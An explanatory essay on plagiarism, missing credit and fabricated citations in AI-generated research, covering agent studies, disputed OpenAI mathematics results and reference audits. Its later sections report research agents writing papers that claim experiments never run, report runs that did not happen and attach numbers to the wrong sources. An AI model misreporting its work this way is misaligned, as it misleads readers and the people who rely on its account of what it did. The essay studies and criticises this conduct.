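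Because of the instruction, the 24% also can't show whether agents plagiarize more than people do, and the study included no human-written papers for comparison. When a reviewer objected, Gupta and Pruthi offered a substitute, using a model to extract complaints of plagiarism from the peer reviews of 990 human-written papers at four conferences in 2016 and 2017. About 3% of the papers had a serious complaint, with rates ranging from 0.8% at ACL to 6.3% at ICLR.

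The comparison is unfair to the AI systems. Gupta and Pruthi themselves argue that experts miss plagiarism unless somebody tells them to look for it, and nobody had told those conference reviewers to look, so the true rate among the human papers could be much higher than 3%. Gupta and Pruthi reply that their findings would matter even if the rates were equal, because AI makes plagiarised papers much cheaper to produce. That seems right, but an argument about volume doesn't show that agents are worse than people.

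### Newer agents

All of these documents came from 2024 systems, and nobody appears to have repeated the full protocol with newer ones. Three studies from 2026 come close to doing so, but their results conflict.

Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar (2026) are the most optimistic. In *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines*, they suggest that agents that work in several steps plagiarise less than a model that answers a single prompt. Six experts rated the novelty of proposals from five systems from 0 to 5. Google's Co-Scientist, in which several agents criticise one another's ideas, and a system based on Gemini 3 Pro both averaged 4.17, while a system that only criticised and revised its own drafts averaged 2.17. But each system contributed only one proposal, so the scores may reflect the proposals more than the systems. The experts also had no instructions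 to search for sources, and Gupta and Pruthi had warned against relying on high scores from such reviewers.

In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) gave agents sets of five papers to start from, collected 219,655 ideas and measured, without relying on human judgment, how far each idea was in meaning from its starting papers. The average distance was 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of the same five. Ideas from GPT-5.4 were closer still, at 0.289, even though the prompts asked for novelty. This suggests that agents rely heavily on what they have just read. It doesn't show plagiarism, since an idea can be close to a paper and cite it properly.

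Zhong and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they compared AI proposals with all the earlier literature in a field. They broke each document into elements such as its problem, approach and research plan, and used a model to check whether an earlier paper already contained each one. In automated research, human papers from 2026 had a weighted overlap of 10.3%, compared with 4.2% to 6.3% for proposals by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For the approach, the element closest to a method, the overlap was 3.4% for the human papers and about 0.5% or less for the proposals.

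This result appears to clear the newer model of plagiarism, at least in one field. Zhong and colleagues warn that it doesn't mean the proposals are more original, because human groups often continue their own earlier work, which raises their overlap. The test also compared each document with only the five most similar papers found by a search of titles and abstracts. If a proposal's source was well disguised, the search might have missed it, just as Gupta and Pruthi's detectors failed to find sources. The 24% figure is therefore still the best direct measurement of idea plagiarism by AI systems, but it describes systems about two years old, and the newer evidence doesn't show whether the rate has risen or fallen.

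### Byeongjun Park and the papers that people forget to cite

Byeongjun Park, a machine learning researcher in South Korea, works on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. In 2025 he told Nature about a manuscript generated by The AI Scientist whose core method closely resembled his own. The manuscript didn't credit him, but it also didn't copy his text, and the methods differed enough that the case wasn't clearly plagiarism.

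Two specialists could agree on every resemblance between Park's paper and the manuscript and still disagree about whether to score the overlap 3 or 4, and so about whether the case counts toward the plagiarism rate. The complaint about credit doesn't depend on that score, because the manuscript should have cited Park's paper if its readers would have wanted to know about it.

The makers of The AI Scientist rejected the charge of plagiarism, replying that many of the uncited overlaps were omissions of a kind common among human authors. Evidence on human papers partly supports them. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *More of the same?*, compared about 26,000 papers from 2015 to 2025 with samples of work from the preceding five years. They looked for passages with very similar meaning and several shared technical terms, but excluded any pair with five identical words in a row, so their method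 detects something like close paraphrase. For 2015, years before researchers could write papers with chatbots, they found 290 pairs of papers with such passages and detected a citation in only 27. For 2025, they found 1,310 pairs and detected a citation in 36.

People were leaving similar work uncited long before AI systems wrote papers, but a similar passage is a much smaller matter than a borrowed method. Even in 2025, the matching passages made up about 1% of the average paper's text, and many may describe common background that needs no reference. Doron-Arad and Mossel stress that similarity alone doesn't imply misconduct. Their figures make it plausible that people often overlook related papers, as the makers claim, but don't show that people present someone else's entire method as new in anything like a quarter of papers.

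In a fair test, experts would receive a shuffled mix of human and AI documents on the same topics and look for plagiarism in each, having been told to presume it. The human documents should be early drafts or proposals, because peer reviewers often add missing references before a paper comes out. All the documents should be rewritten in one style, since Gupta and Pruthi found that a simple classifier could tell AI titles and abstracts from human ones with about 98% accuracy, and experts might learn to do the same. The source authors who confirm the matches shouldn't know which documents came from a machine. The experts should record separately how closely each document's method matches its source and whether the document cites that source. Human and AI documents should omit citations at similar rates if the makers' reply is right, but the AI documents should have many more uncited scores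 of 4 and 5 if the charge of plagiarism is right.

Such a study would need about 160 AI documents and 160 human ones to distinguish reliably between a rate of 24% for the AI documents and, say, 12% for the human ones. At an hour or more per document, experts would have to spend at least 320 hours on it, which may explain why nobody has done it.

### Whether plagiarism requires intent

The student in the lab meeting knew where her method came from, but when an agent reproduces Park's method, perhaps nobody knows its source. The agent's user may never have read Park's paper, and the method may have reached the model through training data that nobody can search. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* that users may plagiarise unknowingly because companies don't disclose what their models draw on.

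One view is that plagiarism requires intent, because it is a form of theft or fraud and nobody commits fraud by accident. Ordinary judgments partly support this, since people blame a student who copies an essay far more than one who forgets a footnote. United States federal rules likewise treat plagiarism as research misconduct only if somebody commits it intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. On this view, a user who honestly believed her agent had invented the method is not a plagiarist, though she should correct the paper when she learns of her mistake.

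This view discourages users from searching for sources. A user who never searches won't find out that she has copied, so she is safer than a careful colleague who finds a doubtful resemblance and has to decide what to do about it. Including recklessness helps, but only if institutions are willing to call it reckless to submit an agent's paper without a search. Park, the injured researcher, would also lose the same citations whether the user had stolen his method or trusted her software.

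On the other view, an unearned claim of originality is enough for plagiarism, because presenting somebody else's work as new misleads readers whatever the author believed. Mossel uses the term "automated plagiarism" for misattribution that comes from the way models generate text and doesn't depend on any researcher's intent. In his account, the model usually doesn't claim a discovery. When the user asks, it reports that it searched and couldn't find the result, and the user then declares the result new. The paper's claim is false even if nobody lied. Mossel expects that much recently published work contains automated plagiarism, though he infers this from how widely researchers use the models and has not measured it.

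Without a further condition, too many people would be at fault under this second view, including anyone who independently rediscovers a known result. So the view has to require that the work drew on the source, and with an agent it is often unclear whether the model recalled an idea or worked it out. The user can't settle this from her own memory, as she could if she had done the work herself. A defender could reply that this uncertainty is a reason to search before claiming novelty. That is sensible advice, but it moves the fault from the false claim to the failure to check, which brings the view closer to the one based on recklessness.

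Mohammad Hosseini and David Resnik, who also co-wrote the review that rejected AI authorship, argue that users of generative AI tools are responsible for avoiding plagiarism. Northwestern University's *Policing plagiarism of ideas in generative AI-assisted research writing* (2026) summarises their commentary in Nature Machine Intelligence. They accept that people who skip their own background research may not know that a tool has plagiarised. They want definitions of research misconduct to state that a person can commit it through a generative AI tool, so that not knowing the tool's sources is no longer an easy excuse.

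The two views conflict less if correcting the paper and penalizing the user are separate decisions. Whether the paper needs correcting should depend on what it contains. If it presents Park's method as new, it needs a reference to Park, and nobody has to establish what the user was thinking. Any penalty should depend on what the user knew and how carefully she looked. This matters because penalties can include dismissal, the loss of grants and the revocation of degrees.

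Gupta and Pruthi's experts often needed more than an hour to check a document for plagiarism, even though they knew their fields. At that rate, the 22 complete drafts from the Purdue experiment would take at least 22 hours of specialist searching. That is a lot of work, but little compared with what the agents saved. The user also shouldn't rely on the agent's own report that it found nothing. She could search for the method's central steps one sentence at a time, as the best system in the 2026 competition did, and ask a specialist whether the idea looks familiar.

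A careful user can still miss the source. If Park then writes to her, she must add the reference on either view, but she need not confess to theft. If she reads his paper, sees that it contains the method and leaves her claim of originality in place, she is plagiarising on either view.

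## Prior work the agent does not mention

A language model often can't identify whether it recalled a lemma from a paper, put it together from known parts or worked it out from scratch, though a mathematician usually can for her own work. Training on a paper slightly adjusts the billions of numbers that make up the model, and nothing in the model records which paper caused which adjustment. If a user asks where an idea came from, the model generates its answer the same way it generates any other text. The answer will often be right for a famous theorem, because thousands of documents name its discoverer, but it may be only a guess for a step from a little-read paper. The user can't tell from the proof either, since a recalled step and a newly derived one can look identical.

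### Acknowledging influences and reporting prior work

Researchers use a reference list both to acknowledge the work that influenced them and to show readers what already exists on the question. They rarely need to separate these purposes, because the papers that influence them are mostly ones they have read, and those are also the ones they know to report.

Suppose a referee tells a mathematician that somebody published her theorem in 1974. The earlier paper didn't influence her, so she has no debt to acknowledge, but she still has to cite it and stop calling the theorem new, because the literature already contains it. Readers who want to build on the theorem also need the earlier paper, which may contain a stronger version or a warning about where the method fails. These reasons apply however she found her proof, so the duty to report prior work also applies to an agent's result, whether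 the model recalled it, assembled it or derived it.

A user often cannot acknowledge what influenced an agent's result, because neither she nor the model can identify it. But she can search for earlier versions of the result and its main steps, and report what she finds. A reasonable standard is the search a specialist would make before claiming novelty. A company announcing a historic breakthrough should search harder than a student posting a small lemma, because far more credit is at stake.

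### Erdős problems that somebody had already solved

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, scattered through more than 1,000 papers and many letters. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, an English mathematician, began collecting them on a website because he found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved. In practice, the site listed a problem as "open" if Bloom had not heard of a solution. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and some of those solutions were already years old.

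In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had solved ten of the open problems. Bloom pointed out that the model had found solutions other people had already published. AI Directory also describes the supposed solutions as matching existing research. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Weil later deleted the post.

GPT-5's literature search was useful. Forgotten solutions are worth finding, and anyone who wants to know whether a problem is really open needs this kind of search. But the announcement falsely presented the results as new discoveries, which briefly gave OpenAI the credit that belonged to the papers' authors.

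Two months later, two hobbyists used GPT-5.2 to prove a result that was already in the literature. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, were giving the model batches of Erdős problems. They had found that it made little progress when told a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problems seem easier. On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for Problem 333, believing it was the first time a language model had resolved, entirely on its own, an Erdős problem that no human had solved. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the problem in a 1977 paper.

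Barreto admitted the mistake, which he said he had now made twice, and asked the site's members to put more effort into literature searches. The problem had already been solved, whether GPT-5.2 recalled the 1977 argument or found its own. But nobody could find an earlier proof for Problem 728, which the pair solved in January 2026.

Later that month, a team led by Google DeepMind reported a systematic test of Gemini on 700 problems that the site listed as open. The team found new solutions to four and forgotten solutions to nine, so more than two-thirds of the successes were already in the literature. The proportion would be lower for famous problems than for these neglected ones, but it suggests that a user who gets an answer to an obscure open problem should presume it has been published until a search suggests otherwise.

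### The unit distance conjecture

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved one of Erdős's best-known conjectures, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Erdős showed that a carefully spaced square grid gives about n to the power 1 + c/log log n pairs, where c is a constant. The c/log log n term shrinks towards zero as n grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do fundamentally better. The model found arrangements with at least n to the power 1 + ε pairs, where ε is a positive constant that does not depend on n. In the version that nine mathematicians checked and simplified, ε is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed positive value refutes the conjecture.

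*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues, also explains which ideas were old and which were new. Erdős's grid comes from the number system that adds √−1 to the rational numbers. Each number of absolute value 1 in that system corresponds to a shift by one unit that pairs many points of the grid with others. The model replaced this system with a sequence of ever larger ones. Each gives a regular array of points in many dimensions, and the model projected these arrays onto the plane.

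The construction needs number systems that can grow without their points becoming too sparse, and these go back to Golod and Shafarevich. It also needs certain prime numbers to split into many factors in those systems, and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had already shown how to arrange this. The counting argument that supplies many numbers of absolute value 1 resembles one by Ellenberg and Venkatesh, although they needed only one such number and the details differ. Alon and colleagues describe letting the number systems grow without limit as a novel ingredient. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said the model had not invented anything fundamentally new.

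In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Melanie Matchett Wood, a Harvard mathematician and one of the nine, objects to how the model handled its sources. She says that the group recognised "very similar ideas in the literature that weren't credited", and that a human who knew those results and left them out would be guilty of "professional malpractice".

Her comparison applies only if the model "knew" the results, and the evidence for that is mixed. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thought the model's chain of thought (the working text it produces before an answer) probably showed that it had used the papers by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. Silicon Reckoner's *About that Erdős problem* quotes the passage, in which Wang also asks whether people who post their work freely mean it to be free for AI systems too. But the model used a weaker form of their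 argument, and Alon and colleagues found its proof unnecessarily subtle as a result. An author with the paper open would probably have quoted the stronger theorem. Perhaps the model had retained the technique without the theorem, or rebuilt part of it. The outside experts saw only an edited version of the model's reasoning, so they couldn't settle the question.

They could still report the prior work. Their paper has more than 30 references and says that the crucial ideas may be attributed to earlier authors "at least in retrospect". That wording credits the earlier mathematicians without claiming to know what influenced the model. OpenAI had asked the group to examine the proof before the announcement, so readers got the missing references on the same day as the result. This was a good arrangement, but it required nine leading mathematicians for a single proof.

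### The sphere-packing proof and a paper from 2016

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI released ten more results. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of its Astra model found the arguments, and people then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts. The model also translated each proof into Lean and wrote an account of how it reached the result.

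One result gives an upper limit on how densely balls of equal size can fill a space of many dimensions. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* describes it as the first improvement since 1978 to a major limit of this kind. The result builds on a method by Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies, which uses a function f and its Fourier transform f̂, which describes f as a combination of waves. The two functions must have the same positive value at zero, f must not be positive beyond some distance r, and f̂ must never be negative.

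Suppose balls of radius r/2 have their centres on a regular lattice, with a volume V of space for each ball. Poisson summation equates the sum of f over all the centres with 1/V times the sum of f̂ over a related lattice. The sum of f is at most f(0), because every centre except the origin lies at least r away and contributes zero or less. The sum of f̂ is at least f̂(0), because none of its terms is negative. So f(0) ≥ f̂(0)/V, and since f(0) = f̂(0), V must be at least 1. The balls therefore fill a share of space no greater than the volume of one ball, and a function with a smaller r gives a tighter limit.

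A good f is hard to find because the conditions restrict both f and f̂. The Mellin transform, M(s) = ∫₀^∞ f(x) xˢ⁻¹ dx, makes the connection between them easier to handle. In n dimensions, the Mellin transform of f̂ at s equals that of f at n − s, multiplied by a known factor, so swapping f for f̂ mostly amounts to replacing s with n − s.

Cohn and Miller (2016), in *Some properties of optimal functions for sphere packing in dimensions 8 and 24*, had written down this relation for the same class of functions. They cited a textbook theorem for it and used it to study the best functions in 8 and 24 dimensions. For example, they conjectured that the transform of the best eight-dimensional function is exactly 1/15 at s = 4, the midpoint of the reflection.

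Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, read OpenAI's account of the discovery two days after its release. In *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, Miller (2026) objects that the account presents the Mellin transform of Cohn–Elkies functions as the first new idea of the work, near the top of the second page. OpenAI did not cite the 2016 paper.

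On this description, the two texts apply the same tool to the same functions for different purposes. Cohn and Miller were looking for patterns in two particular dimensions, while OpenAI's proof improves the limit in very high dimensions. Nobody could have got that theorem just by reading the 2016 paper. On Gupta and Pruthi's five-point similarity scale, this one shared step would hardly justify a 4.

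Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* says the proof depends on an argument from the 2016 paper. Miller told the magazine that the failure seemed "completely systematic" and pointed to research misconduct. His own statement is more measured about the mathematics. He says he is deeply impressed by the result and compares OpenAI to an academic who announces something stunning "while plagiarizing less-critical details". He also says he stopped looking after the second page, so his reading alone can't show that the problem is systematic.

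Miller is sure that the model trained on his paper, and asks what else could explain the similarity. The model could have recalled his use of the identity or come up with the same use independently, since the identity is in a textbook and anyone who has to control a function and its Fourier transform together might try it. The complaint that OpenAI failed to report prior work doesn't depend on which happened, because anyone preparing the manuscript could have found the 2016 paper in a minute. It was the first result in a Google search for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform" until OpenAI's own posting overtook it an hour later.

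Other mathematicians had different complaints, or none. Another of the ten results was that non-sofic groups exist. Groups are collections of objects, such as the symmetries of a shape, with a rule for combining them, and a sofic group is one that simpler groups can approximate in a particular way. The model's key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute these ideas in the paper, but he faulted the publicity. The announcement described the ten problems as having "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade", as Willison (2026) recorded on the day of release. Fournier-Facio thought the two earlier papers showed that people had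 not reached a stalemate.

The computer scientist Henry Yuen found that the model's proof on quantum games started where his 2016 paper had stopped. Both proofs concern two separated players who share quantum particles, and how quickly their chance of winning every round falls as they play more copies of a game at once. Yuen had proved a slow decline, and the model proved an exponential one. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) is "gratified" by the connection but complains that the write-up introduces its crucial step deep in the paper, as if it were obvious. He suspects that specialists in neighbouring fields already know the techniques "in some collective fashion". If so, there may be no single paper to cite, and readers would need a sentence explaining that the tools are familiar in those fields.

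OpenAI told Scientific American that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results and was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians. It promised "small updates" to the paper that week and reworded the claim about a decade without progress. Miller reported on 16 August that he still had no response from the company.

The reply is incomplete because it takes responsibility only for the proofs' correctness, which nobody had disputed. The original announcement had the same gap. It expressed respect for the signers of the Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI and mathematics, and said that attribution should honestly reflect how a result was produced. But it applied that principle only to dividing credit between people and the model, not to the earlier authors whose ideas appear in the proofs.

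Checking sources has become a much bigger job since then. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October 2026 after giving a model about 4,000 problems. The company withdrew three within a day because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Lean can find a false step automatically, but finding a missing reference still requires a literature search. Even at one hour per manuscript, a specialist would need about 18 working weeks to check all 722. That search would still miss unpublished work, which was the issue in September's dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof, described in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

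### Whether uncredited reuse is built in

Mossel argues that these omissions follow from how language models work. He starts from experiments in which researchers extracted passages of training text from models word for word. He expects models to reproduce ideas and proofs too, usually in different words. A model keeps no link between a passage and the documents it came from. A model asked for references afterwards may invent them, and even one that works from retrieved documents can attribute claims to the wrong ones.

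The argument is convincing about acknowledging influences, at least for a model that writes from memory. It is much weaker about reporting prior work, because a search doesn't need the missing link. The search that found Cohn and Miller's paper required only the names of the method and the tool, both of which were in OpenAI's text. An agent can run such a search for every important step after finishing a proof. Mossel's first remedy, that people should check the literature before attributing a model's answer to themselves, also assumes that searching can work.

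Mossel presents two rival accounts of language models, one in which they reason their way to new knowledge and one in which they reproduce other people's work without credit. The results of 2026 are strong evidence that they do more than reproduce. No model could have recalled a published disproof of the unit distance conjecture, because most experts believed the conjecture and nobody had refuted it in 80 years. The same goes for the long-sought complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere, which a language model found, according to Kakaes in *Transformation*. Mossel was writing in early June, before most of the year's results.

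He could reply that the training data is secret and might contain an equivalent result in another language or formulation. That is a serious possibility for an obscure problem, as Erdős's own 1977 solution to Problem 333 shows, but it is hard to believe for a famous one. Anyone who had solved a famous problem would have had every reason to announce it.

A new theorem can contain borrowed steps. The unit distance proof reached a new conclusion, but according to Wood it used ideas similar to earlier ones without crediting them. It therefore fits both of Mossel's accounts, and the useful question is where each step came from. We can't answer that from a model's success on open problems, or from the general fact that models memorise text.

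Mossel argues that nobody can test whether a model reasoned its way to a result without the training code, the training data, the model itself and the full transcript of prompts and responses. He notes that none of the major commercial models comes with public training data, although IBM releases the data for its Granite models. By that standard, his own suspicion that much recent literature contains ideas that models have taken without credit can't be established without these materials either. He suggests comparing how well models answer questions with old answers and questions with new ones, which would need less access. A large gap would suggest that they rely heavily on recall.

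### Tracing an idea to the papers in a prompt

Influence is easier to study when the sources are in the prompt, because an experimenter can remove one and see what changes. Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues did this in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (October 2026). They gave models the titles and abstracts of eight machine learning papers and asked for a research idea in four parts: motivation, core idea, approach and validation plan. The study covered 45,000 ideas from ten models, and the tracing used a subset of five topics.

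To trace an idea, the researchers kept its text fixed and removed one of the eight papers from the prompt. At every position in the text, they compared the probabilities the model gave each possible next fragment with and without that paper. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and, measured in bits, 1 when they don't overlap at all. For example, with all eight papers, a model might give "sparse" an 80% chance of being the next word and "dense" 20%. If removing one paper reverses these figures, the divergence at that word is about 0.28, which means the paper matters a lot there.

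Wang and colleagues averaged the divergences over each part of the idea and converted them into shares that add up to 100% across the eight papers. The paper with the largest share is the leading source for that part. In one example, a paper on linguistic theories had 69.5% of the influence on the motivation, and one on the internal workings of language models had 69.6% of the influence on the core idea and 84.8% on the approach.

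In 79.3% of ideas, one or two papers were the leading sources for all four parts, including 39.5% in which a single paper was the leading source for every part. If each part's leading source had been drawn at random from the eight papers, one or two papers would have led all four parts only about 10% of the time. When a model produced several ideas from the same eight papers, 38.7% to 43.2% of pairs of ideas shared a leading source for a given part, compared with 12.5% by chance. Groups of ideas with more varied sources for the core idea were also more varied, with a correlation of 0.70.

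This tracing could help an agent acknowledge its influences. If one paper has 85% of the influence on a proposed method, the draft should probably cite it, and a person should compare the two. But the scores do not measure intellectual debt. When the researchers shuffled the papers, the one listed first in the prompt received 21.7% to 34.5% of the influence, while no other position received more than 16.4%. Longer abstracts also scored higher. And because the shares always add up to 100%, some paper has to score highest even when none of the eight mattered much.

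The method reveals little about what a model learned in training. If the model learned an idea there, removing a paper that contains it from the prompt changes the predictions very little, so the paper gets a low score even if the idea owes a lot to it. Cohn and Miller's paper might look unimportant for this reason even if it had been in Astra's prompt. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by using papers from 2026 and, for their main comparisons, models from 2025. They acknowledge that a model may still have learned the concepts from earlier work. Their method also needs the model's full probabilities for the next fragment, so they chose models whose weights anyone can download.

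A comparable test for training data would be to retrain the model without Cohn and Miller's paper or any later text that repeats its use of the Mellin transform, and check whether the new model still finds the step. Only the company that built the model could do that, and at great expense. Mossel's proposal for a public, searchable index of training data would be much cheaper. The index could confirm Miller's belief that his paper was in the data, but it could not show whether the model took the step from his paper or worked it out from the textbook identity.

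## References that are invented or do not support the claim

OpenAI's sphere-packing paper failed to credit an existing source. Agents also invent sources, or cite real ones for claims they don't contain. A checker can catch some of these errors in seconds, but must read the cited paper to catch others.

### Four faults and how to catch them

A fabricated reference cites a work that doesn't exist, and a checker can usually detect it by searching for the title. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) describe one that a language model generated during a 2025 study. It credits Schleider, Abel and Weisz with a 2022 article on single-session interventions for mental health in the Annual Review of Clinical Psychology. Schleider has published on such interventions, Abel and Weisz have published with Schleider, and the volume number fits the year. But the article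 doesn't exist, and its DOI (the permanent identifier that a publisher or repository gives a paper) leads nowhere.

When a reference gives the wrong details for a real work, the checker has to compare each detail with the publisher's record. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, learned from Google Scholar that a paper in a dental journal had cited him, but he didn't recognise the reference. The title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference named Nature as the journal and gave a DOI that didn't lead to the preprint. A co-author of the dental paper blamed a suggestion from a language model. If the title had changed much more, a checker would probably have concluded that the work didn't exist.

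A reference can also be correct in every detail and still not support the claim. A checker can discover this only by reading the cited work. For example, The AI Scientist credited the LSTM to Goodfellow (2016). That work exists, so a title search would not have revealed the error.

The last fault is to cite a work for a number it doesn't contain. The checker has to find the number in the source and confirm that it measures what the claim says it does. People make this mistake too. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* reports that an audit in The Lancet, a medical journal, found 4,406 fabricated references. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) gives the audit's figure as 4,046, so somebody apparently swapped two digits. Anyone who copied the first figure and cited The Lancet for it would make this mistake.

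### Why agents make these errors

A language model that doesn't search writes a reference as it writes any other text, by predicting likely fragments. Once it has written a psychologist's surname, the names of her usual co-authors and a journal in her field become likely, and nothing checks that the combination exists. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) summarises a 2023 test in which two researchers checked 636 references that models had written for short literature reviews. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%, often by attaching real authors to fictitious titles. In the 2025 study that produced the Schleider reference, GPT-4o invented nearly 20% of 176 references, and 45% of the genuine ones contained errors.

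Editing can also introduce a false reference after the author has checked the list. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in health care at Columbia University and led the Lancet audit, described such a case to a Chinese journalist in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026). He had used an AI chat tool to polish a commentary and had checked all its citations, but he missed a fake one that the tool had added. The journal's editor queried it.

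Agents with search tools may look up a work without reading it. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a search returns each result's title, web address and a short extract, and the agent needs a separate command to open the page. An agent that cites a paper after the search alone may know only a few sentences of its abstract. The reference will probably be genuine, but the agent won't have seen any limitation that appears only in the body of the paper. How often this happens is unclear because, according to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no current benchmark follows a claim from its citation through to the supporting passage and the reliability of the source.

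An agent can lose track of where its own numbers came from. An experiment may write a mean, a standard deviation and a running time to a file. A later step summarises the file, and another drafts the paper from the summary. If a number loses its label along the way, the agent drafting the paper has a real number but has to guess what it measures.

### *Beyond fabrication*

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, October 2026) measured how often this happens. The sources it traced were the agents' own result files, not cited papers. The files came from *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 15 tasks in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Each task starts from a real paper and an unpublished follow-up idea from one of its authors. The agent receives the paper, its code and data, and the conditions a good follow-up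 must meet. It then runs the experiments and writes the new paper, with internet access and no time limit.

Nine agents attempted every task. They ran on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, four Claude models (Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5), DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. GPT-6 Astra also graded the 135 papers. No paper met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent had never done or because their numbers contradicted its records.

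Alfaqeeh and colleagues wanted to know whether the agents had invented those numbers, so they extracted 256 numbers from 18 of the papers. An annotator saw each number's surrounding sentence or table cell and its three closest matches in the agent's result files, and could open other files. A second annotator independently labelled 48 of the numbers and agreed with the first on 94% of them. Forty-five of the 256 were settings or extraction errors, which left 211 reported results.

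| Label | Meaning | Results | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A file gives this value for the quantity described | 158 | 75% |
| Wrong source | The value occurs only for another experiment, measure or run | 47 | 22% |
| Not found | No file supports the value | 6 | 3% |

The sample deliberately included many numbers that an automatic check had already traced. After correcting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers had the wrong source. Their corrected figures also imply that between a quarter and a third of all results in these papers were unsupported.

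In one paper, the agent credited its new method with a fidelity of 0.9992 that belonged to the baseline it was being compared with. Another reported a standard deviation of 0.045 as an error rate, and a third presented the result of a single run as the average of three. These are real numbers credited to the wrong source, and the author can correct them from the agent's files. An invented number has no experiment behind it, so the author has to delete it or run the experiment. Both kinds of error mislead readers, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues argue that agents could avoid most of the wrong-source errors by inserting values directly from labelled files instead of retyping them.

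The 81% may be too high, because large result files contain so many values that an invented number can match one by chance. When the researchers slightly altered the reported numbers to make them wrong, 88% of the altered values still matched something in the files. An annotator who found such a match could label an invented number "wrong source". This may have happened with a reported multiplier of 1.57, whose only match was a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds. The baseline's fidelity is much less likely to have matched by chance, because the two values agreed to four digits and measured the same quantity. The "not found" numbers are also uncertain, since an agent may have calculated one without saving it or taken it from another paper.

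The benchmark's grader found a similar pattern, with papers failing 52% of the checks that compared the text with the code and 38% of those that traced numbers, but only about 1% of those for results written directly into the code. Typical faults were claiming 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, or ten runs when there had been nine. Alfaqeeh and colleagues see these as careless reporting, but a paper that claims a tenth run still reports an experiment that never took place. The number of failures also depends on the grader. When they had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, it passed 12 on integrity, compared with six under GPT-6 Astra.

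To trace numbers on a larger scale, they wrote a program that looks for more than a matching value. It compares the set of words around the number in the paper, C, with the set of words labelling the matching entry in the file, E, and calculates

|C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|),

which is the number of shared words, scaled down when either set is long. If the paper has nine words around the number, the file has four and they share three, the score is 3/√(10 × 9), or about 0.32. The program accepts a number if its score is at least 0.12 and beats the scores of ten slightly altered values. It accepted an entropy of 0.8749 because a file listed 0.87487 under "half_chain_entropy_bits". It rejected a result of 0.1000 that matched 24 entries, because the best of them was a configuration setting.

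The program accepted 85 numbers, 78 of which the annotators had judged traceable. But it misses most traceable numbers, so a rejection is not evidence of an error. Across 14,577 numbers in 99 papers, it traced an average of 76% for GPT-6 Astra, 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol and between 8% and 17% for the other seven agents. The gap is probably real, since the program recognised traceable numbers from GPT-5.6 Sol about as often as those from the other agents. However, only four of GPT-6 Astra's papers were included.

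### Fabricated references in published papers

Topaz and his colleagues carried out the largest audit that tried to identify individual fabricated references. HealthDay's *Audit Study Reveals Fabricated References Used in Number of Medical Papers* (2026) reports that they scanned 2,471,758 open-access biomedical papers published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. Their automated system, which used a language model to separate fakes from formatting problems, checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fakes in 2,810 papers. Topaz puts its accuracy at 91%. Review articles, on which clinical guidelines often depend, had a 57% higher rate of fabrication than other papers.

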